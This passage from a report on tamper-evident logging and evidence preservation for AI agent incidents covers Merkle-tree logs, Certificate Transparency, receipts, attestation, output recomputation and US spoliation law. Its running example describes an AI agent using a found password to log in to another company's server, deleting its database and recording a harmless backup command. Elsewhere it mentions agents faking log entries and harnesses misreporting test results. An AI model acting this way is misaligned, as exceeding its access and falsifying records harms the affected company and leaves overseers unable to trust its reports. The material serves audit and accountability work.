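A developer could provide valid proofs of both kinds and still deceive people by keeping two logs. In the log shown to the customer, entry 3 records that the agent found a password. The log shown to the regulator records that the customer gave the agent the password. Each log has its own signed heads and only adds entries at the end, so every proof the developer gives to either party is valid. Cryptographers call this a split view, and neither the customer nor the regulator can detect it alone.

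If the developer shows a customer one log and a regulator a different one, the two can detect this by comparing the heads they received. The developer cannot produce a consistency proof between the two heads. Because it signed both, the pair is evidence that anyone can check, including a court that trusts neither the customer nor the regulator.

Gossip is the routine exchange of heads between auditors. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a head pass it on immediately, so that each head reaches at least one honest auditor. A witness compares heads in a more organised way, storing the last head it saw and signing a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If all auditors require the same witness's signature, the developer can't maintain two logs unless the witness colludes. The witness handles only hashes and never needs to see an entry.

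Schneier and Kelsey describe an arrangement in which several logging machines periodically write one another's latest chain values into their own logs. If someone later rewrote one log, all the others would still hold chain values from the old version. This would help little if the developer ran all the machines, but more if other organisations ran some of them.

### What happened on the web

Certificate Transparency has applied these methods at large scale since 2013. A web certificate is a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, which someone then used to intercept traffic from Iran. *Our Story*, the project's own history, describes Certificate Transparency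 as a response to that attack.

A certificate authority now submits its certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time. Chrome and Apple have required certificates issued since 2018 to comply with their logging policies, so an unlogged certificate is of little use against most people's browsers. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2017 the logs exposed thousands of certificates that Symantec had issued improperly, and all major platforms eventually stopped trusting the company's certificates.

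Log operators have also come under scrutiny. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, showed that the Spanish operator Izenpe was signing two logs with the same key. He submitted a certificate to the little-watched test log and got a receipt that browsers would accept as coming from the production log. More than 24 hours later, the production log still did not contain the certificate. Izenpe explained that it had set up the test log for customers and had been wrong to reuse the key, but Google still removed the log from Chrome. Andrew Ayer, a developer who monitors such logs, had argued that an operator must not be able to excuse a signed head by saying it came from another log, since any dishonest operator could say the same. That seems right, and the same rule would need to apply to an AI developer's "test environment".

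The system has also recorded misconduct that nobody noticed at the time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. All twelve were in public logs. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it should have caught them, especially since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to such certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filtering could not handle the volume of notices, and it had not enabled alerts for all of its domains because the monitoring was so noisy. After outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before a third, on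 a public mailing list, got their attention. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Most software that connects to an address like 1.1.1.1 does not require a logging receipt, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs altogether. An AI agent's actions can go unlogged in a similar way. The freight company's server accepted a password without requiring proof that the agent's actions were being logged, so a developer could have left them out, and a Merkle tree would not reveal the omission.

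Checking whether a log contains an entry can reveal private information. A browser could ask a log to prove that it contains a certificate, but the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* proposes that Chrome instead send Google a sample of receipts from users who have agreed to share data, for Google to check later. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the Chrome team said in March 2025 that such checks were regularly reporting violations by two of DigiCert's logs, and asked that the logs stop accepting certificates. A regulator that requests an inclusion proof for a single entry similarly reveals what it is investigating. To obscure this, it could request proofs for a batch of unrelated entries at the same time.

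Most failures of these logs have been accidents. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (Ayer) counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributes most of the 23 to software design, two to cosmic rays and only one to a security compromise. Four of the fatal failures involved inconsistent heads. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Topletz, 2017) reports that in one of these four, the log published heads that contradicted each other after an outage at Amazon's storage service triggered an automatic restoration of old data. Inconsistent heads from an AI developer would therefore prove that its log had not worked as intended, but would be weak evidence that anyone had meant to deceive.

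### The time before a head is published

The developer can change an entry undetected until it publishes a head that covers that entry. Suppose it publishes a head every hour, on the hour. The freight agent logs in at 02:10 and deletes the database at 02:25. An engineer who receives an alarm at 02:30 has half an hour to rewrite entry 3. The head published at 03:00 will then cover the false version, and every later proof will confirm it. If the engineer rewrote the entry after 03:00 instead, it would no longer match the published head.

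The length of the delay therefore limits the harm. One of Google's certificate logs once included some certificates about 2.2 hours too late. A participant in *Google Aviator incident under investigation* argued that the log could have hidden an improper certificate only for that long, since all the certificates eventually appeared.

Shorter intervals cost more if publication costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish heads on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They measured the computing work each publication required and projected prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it. The unprotected periods are based on a rate of one event per second.

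| Events covered by each head | Longest unprotected period | Cheaper network, per 100,000 events | Ethereum itself, per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

A large developer could pay far less per event, because a single head can cover all its agents. At the same prices, publishing one head a minute for a year would cost about $1,200 on the cheaper network and $3.6 million on Ethereum itself. Emailing the heads to a witness would cost almost nothing.

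A developer in trouble might publish a head late and blame an outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system and note that somebody has to check that heads arrive regularly. If there is a fixed schedule, the developer at least has to explain a missing head.

Trusted timestamps address the related problem of backdated logs. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the developer sends a hash of the log, but not the log itself, to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. A timestamp for 03:00 that night shows that the log existed by then, so the developer can't have written it after the freight company's letter arrived. Crosby and Wallach suggest printing a head in a newspaper after each round of entries, which serves the same purpose.

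But a timestamp does not show that the stamped log was the only one. The developer could have two versions stamped at 03:00, keep both, and produce whichever suits it once the facts are known. The timestamping authority would have no reason to object, because it does not check whether one hash follows from another. Witnesses do, so they are more valuable than timestamps when the developer itself is under suspicion.

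### Designs for AI agents

Several groups have recently adapted these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) uses the Merkle-tree log of Certificate Transparency to record actions an agent takes through the operating system. *NovaFabric* signs the record of a complete agent session, obtains a trusted timestamp for it and adds it to a Merkle tree that it keeps separately for each customer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts hashes on a blockchain and keeps sensitive records off it. It also warns that a log within the operator's own "trust domain" still requires trust in the operator.

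*Agent Flight Recorder* reports the most complete measurements. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which safety rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what command ran, and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that had delegated the task. In the freight case, the entry for the login would include a hash of the old file, so an investigator who found a copy could confirm that it matched what the agent had read.

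The system leaves out the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. These are fair reasons for a business that uses another company's model, but they apply much less to a developer that logs its own. Ezell and colleagues want reasoning text because it is relevant to every possible cause of an incident.

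The recorder links events in a hash chain, gathers every 100 into a Merkle tree and publishes a head for each batch. Logging an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but the system could do this in the background. These figures come from simulated work on a single computer. A replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

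The processing and storage that tamper-evident logging requires are not a serious objection to it. For the developer with 10 million agent runs a day, 50 events per run would mean about 5,800 events a second and 256 gigabytes a day, roughly an eighth of the space that its compressed transcripts would take. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 10,500 events a second on one processor core when another machine did the signing.

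The threat model is a more important limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes an adversary who takes over the agent's computer, and it protects what the system recorded before the takeover. Publishing a head outside the company also protects the records up to that point against a developer that later decides to rewrite them. It does not protect against a developer that planned ahead and fed the recorder false events or kept some actions out of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of the system.

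Bindschaedler and colleagues make a more debatable case for the blockchain. They argue that timestamp authorities and transparency logs work only if the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust, whereas anyone can check a public blockchain. This argument fits the freight company well, since it had never heard of the developer before the incident. But the company would still need to know which blockchain account belonged to the developer, and the design relies on the developer having announced that beforehand. A law that named an acceptable witness would settle the matter more simply. The researchers accept that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and they did not test their system against either.

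If the developer loses the log entries, the published head (32 bytes on the blockchain) still proves that some log existed, but nobody can recover the entries from it.

### Deleting personal data

A tamper-evident log can be compatible with a person's right to have data deleted. The usual method is to keep the contents of an entry outside the tree and put only their hash inside. The developer can then delete the contents and leave the hash in place, and every proof for the remaining entries still works. An auditor can see that an entry existed at that position but can no longer read it.

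The hash may still reveal who the person is. If an entry contains only a ten-digit phone number, an ordinary graphics card can hash all 10 billion possibilities in seconds and find the one that matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the entry before hashing it and destroying that value along with the contents. It can also encrypt the contents and hash the encrypted version, as Schneier and Kelsey did. Destroying the encryption key then makes every copy of the contents unreadable, including those in forgotten backups.

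Deleting an encryption key doesn't help if someone can regenerate it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a master key generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a key for each event. An auditor can therefore receive the keys to three events out of a thousand and read only those. But if the developer deletes one event's key, anyone with the batch key can generate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the developer must destroy or replace the batch key, but under their formula the master key can regenerate the original batch key. Their records also contain a hash of the unencrypted contents, so even after the keys are gone, someone might still recover a short, predictable entry by guessing it and checking the guess against the hash.

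It is unsettled whether any of this satisfies the law. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Personal data includes any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. A hash of encrypted data seems very hard to link to anyone once the key is destroyed. But the record may also keep the time, the tool and the identity of the system in plain text, and together these could identify one user. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose key destruction as a practical method but do not claim it is legally sufficient. They think the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, and how long the developer keeps that data. Putting the hash on a blockchain adds a further problem, because no one could remove it if a court later decided it was personal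 data.

Allowing deletion also lets a dishonest developer erase the entry about the password and cite the customer's privacy as an excuse. Crosby and Wallach propose a partial remedy called safe deletion. Whoever creates an entry can mark it as important, and each node in the tree carries the mark if anything beneath it does. The hashes cover the marks as well. The keeper can then delete a whole branch and prove from the one remaining node that nothing in the branch was marked. In their design, however, the parties that submit entries are separate from the keeper and apply the marks honestly. An AI developer usually both creates the entries and keeps the log, so an outsider would have to set the marking rule in advance, for example that every entry involving a login or a deletion counts as important.

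## Omitted and false entries

A tamper-evident log exposes later changes, but it doesn't prove that its entries were true when written or that it records every event.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. A harness is the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually writes the transcript too. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected neither the omissions nor the insertions.

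Harnesses also omit entries unintentionally. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model to send a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, but all 19 looked complete.

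Investigators need something to compare a record with, because careful reading alone is a poor way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. The model that flagged the most records flagged 85 per cent of the altered ones, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

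### Numbered entries and heartbeats

The simplest measure is to number every entry, so that a jump from 4,111 to 4,113 shows that an entry is missing. This works best if the component that assigns the numbers is not the one that writes the log. For example, if the server running the model numbered each reply, a harness that dropped one would leave a gap, although numbering can't reveal the omission of an event that never received a number.

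A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing is happening. If the developer's recorder writes one every minute and someone switches it off from 02:05 to 02:30, about 25 heartbeats will be missing. Without heartbeats, the gap could look like a period with no activity. A year of these heartbeats takes about 270 megabytes at 512 bytes an entry, the size measured for *Agent Flight Recorder*.

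Together, heartbeats and numbered entries show that the recorder was running and that no numbered entry has disappeared. They don't show what happened during a gap, and a crash leaves the same gap as a deliberate shutdown. Both also rely on whoever issues them, usually the developer. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, suggests that selected outside services send signed heartbeats throughout an agent's session, whether or not the agent contacts them. Nobody has built this yet, and Figuera only partly solves the problem of getting the heartbeats past the company that runs the agent.

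### Receipts

A receipt is a signed statement that an interaction took place, held by someone other than the log's keeper. A developer could sign one for each user request and promise to log the request, much as certificate logs do. If the developer later could not produce an inclusion proof, the user would have signed evidence of an omission. But the freight company was not a user, so it would have had no receipt.

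In Figuera's design, called Sello, the service that the agent contacts signs a receipt. The receipt gives the time, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and hashes of what the service received and returned. The service encrypts these details so that only the agent's owner can read them, then publishes the receipt in a public log. The company running the agent cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time in Figuera's tests.

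The owner still has to trust the service not to collude with the company running the agent, and the public log to return every matching receipt. Valid proofs for ten receipts do not show whether another ten exist. The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services have no reason to take part.

Sello would also have missed the freight incident. The service identifies whose key to use from the agent's authorisation token, and an agent that logs in with a password from an old file presents no token. The design suits agents that stay within their permissions, but victims often need evidence about agents that exceeded them.

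Collecting a receipt for everything may be impractical, so auditors might hold only a sample. Suppose they have independent receipts for a random 1 per cent of interactions, and the developer doesn't know which. Each interaction it hides has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice, so the chance that the receipts expose at least one of *n* hidden interactions is:

1 − 0.99^n

For 300 hidden interactions this is about 95 per cent, but for five it is only about 5 per cent.

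| Interactions hidden | Receipts for 1% | Receipts for 10% | Receipts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore deters a developer from habitually omitting entries, but hardly deters it from removing a single incident. The freight agent interacted with the company's server three times: it logged in, listed the databases and deleted one. If the developer omitted all three interactions, a 1 per cent sample would expose the omission about 3 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, auditors would need receipts for about 63 per cent of all interactions. Requiring a receipt for every action of a few dangerous kinds, such as deletions on other companies' servers, would be more efficient.

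The formula also assumes that auditors are as likely to hold a receipt for a hidden interaction as for any other. If receipts come only from customers on good terms with the developer, the real chance of detection could be much lower.

### Records that other people keep

Many outsiders already keep their own records of events that the developer also logs. An investigator should check that every relevant event in the outside record appears in the developer's log, to find omissions, and that every outside action in the log appears in the outside record, to find invented entries. If the freight company's server recorded a deletion at 02:25 and the transcript shows a harmless backup command, at least one of the two records is wrong.

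Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work. They placed a second recorder outside the harness to copy every message between the harness and the model and to log every process started and file changed. Software then compared the two records using rules fixed before the runs. It detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

In an earlier test, the software caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of harmless quirks in how the harnesses wrote their logs. The researchers reduced the false alarms to one by adding exemptions after they had seen the records. An auditor will therefore probably need to learn each log format before relying on a mismatch as evidence of alteration.

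Recording messages alone is not enough. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The copied messages contained the same false result, but the second recorder had also recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code revealed the false report in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

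The second record took up at least 1.08 times as much space as the record it checked. For the developer with 10 million runs a day, duplicating all three storage tiers would add roughly $3,000 a month, a modest price for such an effective check.

All of this assumes that whoever runs the second recorder is honest. Dai and colleagues tested their recorder against copies kept by the model supplier, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. A business that rents a model can use the same check, but a frontier developer running its own model is also the supplier, so it would only be comparing its records with its own copies.

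A developer that controls its own logs needs matching records from a network provider, a cloud host or the services its agents contact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap the network traffic of an AI computing cluster. The device is meant for parties, such as rival states, that have no processor they both trust. So far it is a schematic design, and someone would still have to interpret the raw evidence it produced.

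Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper in advance for each kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. The second record should contain only the fields needed to settle the question, because it is another store of private data.

The recommendation also applies to human approvals. In another of Zhao's email cases, the agent's chat interface logged that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that stores approvals has a complete log with no approval for that email. The chat entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under that user's account, so it can't replace the missing approval. Even a genuine approval would not show what the user understood.

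### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Even an honest developer can pass on a false record if its agent faked some of the entries, as agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. The usual principle is that a system should not be able to tamper with whatever records it.

Operating systems have long applied this principle to ordinary programs. To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the protected core of the system, which can refuse or record it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's model should be treated as an untrusted user, with the surrounding software acting as the kernel. In all four popular open-source agents they examined, this separation was missing because the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

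The operating system has to deny the agent's account permission to change the log or stop the recorder. Telling the agent not to touch its log is not enough. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model itself applies written security guidance, and that later text can override it.

The recorder should also capture actions where they take effect rather than rely on the agent's account of them. In the freight case, it would copy the command on its way to the server, regardless of what the agent later wrote about a backup. This works only if all the agent's traffic passes through the recorder. In their strictest tests, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the recording software, and no connection bypassed it.

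Some designs protect the record from the model but not from the developer. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. If the model reports five search results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. The receipts also expose calls that the model invented or omitted. But the developer controls the signing software, so outsiders have to trust the developer to run it unmodified.

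### Attestation and physical control of the machine

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a remote machine has loaded. When the software starts in a protected environment, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer certifies the key. The outsider compares the hash with that of the logging software the developer promised to use. The same method can cover the processors that run the model, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

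For the freight company, attestation could rule out a modified recorder that skipped logins to outside servers. It would not show that every action passed through the recorder, or that the recorder received true information. Verifying an attestation is quick. Figures in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that it took about 14 milliseconds on one Intel-based system, not counting the time to create and send the attestation.

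The outsider has to trust both the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. These protected environments are designed mainly to keep out other software, including the machine's own operating system. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could extract protected secrets from current server processors and, in some cases, forge attestations. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type were still outside the scope of its protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a trend toward accepting weaker physical protection in exchange for very low overhead.

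That compromise may be acceptable to a business renting machines from a cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building and usually has no stake in the business's disputes. It is much less acceptable when an AI developer runs the recorder in its own data centre, because the party under suspicion also controls physical access.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for the machine's chip, so that outsiders can tell whose premises it is on. The proposal explicitly does not cover attackers with physical access to that organisation's machines. It can't reassure anyone who distrusts the organisation, but it could help confirm that a recorder is running at a cloud company or an auditor's site, where an attested recorder would be more convincing.

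### Recomputing the model's output

A log can also be wrong about which model wrote the text, or how it ran. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks systematically kept its models from choosing the most likely next token. A log from that period could name the right model and still mislead readers about how it ran.

An auditor can test the log by rerunning the model, but an auditor who required an exact match would often accuse honest developers of false entries. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of processor and on which other requests the server is handling. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to pick the most likely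 token every time.

In two methods from 2025, the auditor checks a logged output by feeding it and its prompt through the model in one pass instead of generating the text again. This is faster and shows what the model computes at every position. The auditor then has to decide whether any differences are small enough to be rounding errors.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the developer save a fingerprint of the model's internal values when it first generates the text. For every 32 tokens, the fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. A computer stores each number as a scale and a set of digits, so the auditor recomputes the values and compares the two parts separately. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 scales differ, or if the digits differ too much where the scales agree.

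In the *TOPLOC* experiments, honest reruns on different processors and software never produced more than 28 mismatched scales. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method therefore had no false positives or false negatives in these tests, which used models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt and light retraining are harder to detect. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about twice the size of the text.

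Karvonen and colleagues object that such a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Their main method, Token-DiFR, also checks how the software chose each token. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who has the seed can therefore reproduce the noise and measure how far the logged token fell short of the expected one:

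gap = (s_a + T·g_a) − (s_b + T·g_b)

Here *a* is the token the auditor's copy chooses, *b* is the logged token, *s* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the auditor's choice totals 7.31 and the logged token totals 7.30, rounding could easily explain the difference, but a logged total of 2.10 would be very suspicious. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens.

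Token-DiFR needed no more than 300 tokens to reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test missed a small change in sampling temperature when the developer and auditor might be using different processors, but detected it when their equipment matched. The method adds only the seed to the log.

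Both groups mainly tested for faults that affect a model's entire output. Rewriting a single line of the freight transcript would leave far fewer altered tokens to examine, although words the model would not have chosen with that seed should produce large gaps. Neither method can show that a whole run is missing from the log.

Developers could simplify the comparison by eliminating the numerical variation. Popular software for running models now offers this option, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *Vosti* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that its results stay identical to the last bit however the server groups its requests, as long as the model and equipment stay the same. An auditor with the same set-up could then just check whether the two outputs are equal.

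Rerunning a 200,000-token transcript to check it would cost about a dollar at $5 per million tokens. Auditors can rerun a random sample for routine checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model on strangers' computers, used *TOPLOC* and noted that contributors had an incentive to be honest about everything because they could not predict which outputs would be checked. After a known incident, the auditor should rerun the whole transcript.

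Access to the model is harder to arrange. Both methods require its weights, the learned numbers that define it, which most frontier developers keep secret. The developer would have to preserve the exact version involved in the incident and let an auditor run it on equipment the auditor trusts. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it, could make this access unnecessary. But Ong and colleagues estimated that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

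## Preservation duties and chain of custody

A model can be rerun to check a transcript only if someone kept the model. Months or years can pass between an incident and a court hearing, and by then a developer will normally have replaced models, deleted old logs and lost staff. Forensic investigators have established procedures for keeping evidence intact that long, but they developed them for computers they could physically remove.

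### Copying a device

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard on collecting digital evidence, and NIST's guidance on computer forensics describe broadly the same steps. Suppose an investigator arrives at the freight company the morning after its database vanished. The investigator first disconnects the server from the network so that nobody can wipe it remotely. Cutting the power would erase the working memory, which may still hold traces of the login, so it makes sense to copy the memory before turning the server off.

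Next the investigator copies the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets read commands through and stops write commands. Without one, starting the server could change file dates. The copy covers the whole disk, including space marked as empty, where pieces of the deleted database may survive. If the original and the copy have the same hash, they are identical. The investigator then locks the original away and works on a second copy, so that a mistake in the analysis does not destroy evidence.

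Chain of custody is the documented history of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Under the ISO standard, the record identifies each item, lists who had access to it, when, where and why, and notes any unavoidable change and the person responsible. A hash taken at the first copy can show that a disk's contents have not changed since then, even if the disk was left unsecured, but it cannot reveal changes made before that copy.

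A car's event data recorder suits this routine quite well, and the parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* could argue over data recovered from the car itself. The freight agent's transcript doesn't suit it, because the transcript may be spread across hundreds of machines that also serve other customers.

### Evidence that nobody can carry away

| Step | Logs in a developer's cloud system | The model |
|---|---|---|
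| Isolate | Suspend automatic deletion and lock the accounts involved | Stop giving the version new work, but do not erase it |
| Copy | Export the relevant records or take a snapshot of a virtual disk | Save the weights and the software and settings needed to run them |
| Hash | Hash the export immediately, because the live system keeps changing | Hash the weights and compare with the deployment records |
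| Log transfers | Record who ran the export, how, and who can still alter the source | Record everyone who can read or replace the saved version |
| Analyse copies | Search a copy of the export | Rerun the model with simulated tools |

The export is the weakest step because the developer's staff usually select which records to copy from a cloud system, whereas an investigator with a disk copies everything and selects afterwards. If the staff export only the freight agent's actions from 02:00 to 02:30, they will miss that another agent found the password at 01:40 and passed it on. The custody record should therefore include the exact search and the number of records it returned. Ideally, an outsider would choose the search.

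A rerun needs simulated tools because, with live ones, the model could log in to the freight company's server again. A business that rents its model can't save the weights itself, so it has to ask the supplier to keep them.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a developer spend the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. The response team would secure the logs, record the versions of the model and any evaluations, restrict access, and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. Xiyue describes the proposal as early-stage, but preserving evidence first seems right because staff who have already decided that an agent made a simple mistake are unlikely to save the records that would show otherwise.

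The developer has to freeze more than the logs and weights. System prompts and tool settings can change several times a day while the model's version number stays the same. Monitoring alerts show whether an alarm went off at 02:26 and who dismissed it. Staff messages show what people knew and when, which is often the best evidence of intent, but many messaging systems delete them automatically. Public statements can change too. In its subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the event partly by referring to OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026".

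Storage cost is a weak reason to discard a model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which costs about $80 a month at the price of $20 per terabyte used earlier. The security risk of keeping another copy of valuable weights is a more serious concern.

### When US law requires preservation

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. It arises when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation. The federal appeals court for New York stated that test in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), one of the precedents cited by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI. Once the duty arises, the party must suspend routine deletion of relevant material, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

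If the freight agent's developer saw an alarm at 02:30 and realised its agent had deleted a stranger's database, it should probably have foreseen a claim that morning. If nobody noticed, and the transcript expired on day 30 under an ordinary retention policy, the freight company's letter on day 34 came too late to create a duty to preserve it. A company that expects only to be a witness, such as the freight company's network provider, usually has no duty until it receives a subpoena. The freight company would be wise to ask the provider for its traffic records at once.

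Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs it for electronic information. The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it through further disclosure. What the court may do next depends on prejudice and intent:

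- If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
- Only if the party acted with intent to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

Even gross carelessness does not meet the second test. Suppose the freight company writes on day 10 and the developer's legal team forgets to switch off automatic deletion. The court might let the jury hear about the loss or make the developer pay costs. If an engineer instead reads the letter and wipes the transcript to defeat the claim, the court could tell the jury to assume that the transcript was damaging to the developer. The two losses may look the same from outside, so the staff messages matter. The New York appeals court requires proof of intent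 only on the balance of probabilities, according to a 2025 decision that News Plaintiffs cite.

If a party breaks a court order, Rule 37(b) separately lets a judge treat disputed facts as established or exclude that party's evidence. News Plaintiffs cite decisions holding that ordinary negligence can be enough for these sanctions. An explicit preservation order therefore helps an injured party much more than the general duty to preserve evidence.

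Destroying evidence can also be a crime. Section 1519 of the federal criminal code prohibits knowingly destroying, concealing or falsifying a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if that matter is only contemplated. Section 1512(c)(1) prohibits corruptly destroying or concealing a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, such as a federal court case, even one that has not started. Both carry up to 20 years in prison. Neither applies when someone merely forgets to turn off a deletion schedule.

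### What a certified hash proves

Before a jury can consider a transcript, the party offering it must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the transcript is what the party claims it is. One way to meet this standard is to describe the system that produced the transcript and show that it gives accurate results.

Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace live testimony to authenticate electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file and verified by digital identification, normally a matching hash. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and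 certificate. The other side can still argue that the contents are false, irrelevant or inadmissible for another reason.

The qualified person may be the developer's own employee. Suppose that at 02:40 an engineer deletes the entry about the password, and at 09:00 a colleague who doesn't know about the deletion exports the transcript and certifies its hash. Every later copy will match that hash and the certificate will be truthful, but the court will have an authentic copy of a doctored file. Later copies would also match if the colleague exported only seven of the eight entries by mistake, because the hash covers only the exported data. An earlier log head or a counterpart record could expose either problem.

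### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. Other publishers brought similar claims. The dispute is about copyright rather than an accident, but much of the evidence is in OpenAI's records of what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI was deleting some of those records.

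OpenAI kept most consumer conversations indefinitely. If a user deleted a chat or chose the "Temporary Chat" setting, OpenAI purged the chat within 30 days. It also deleted records from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, after 30 days.

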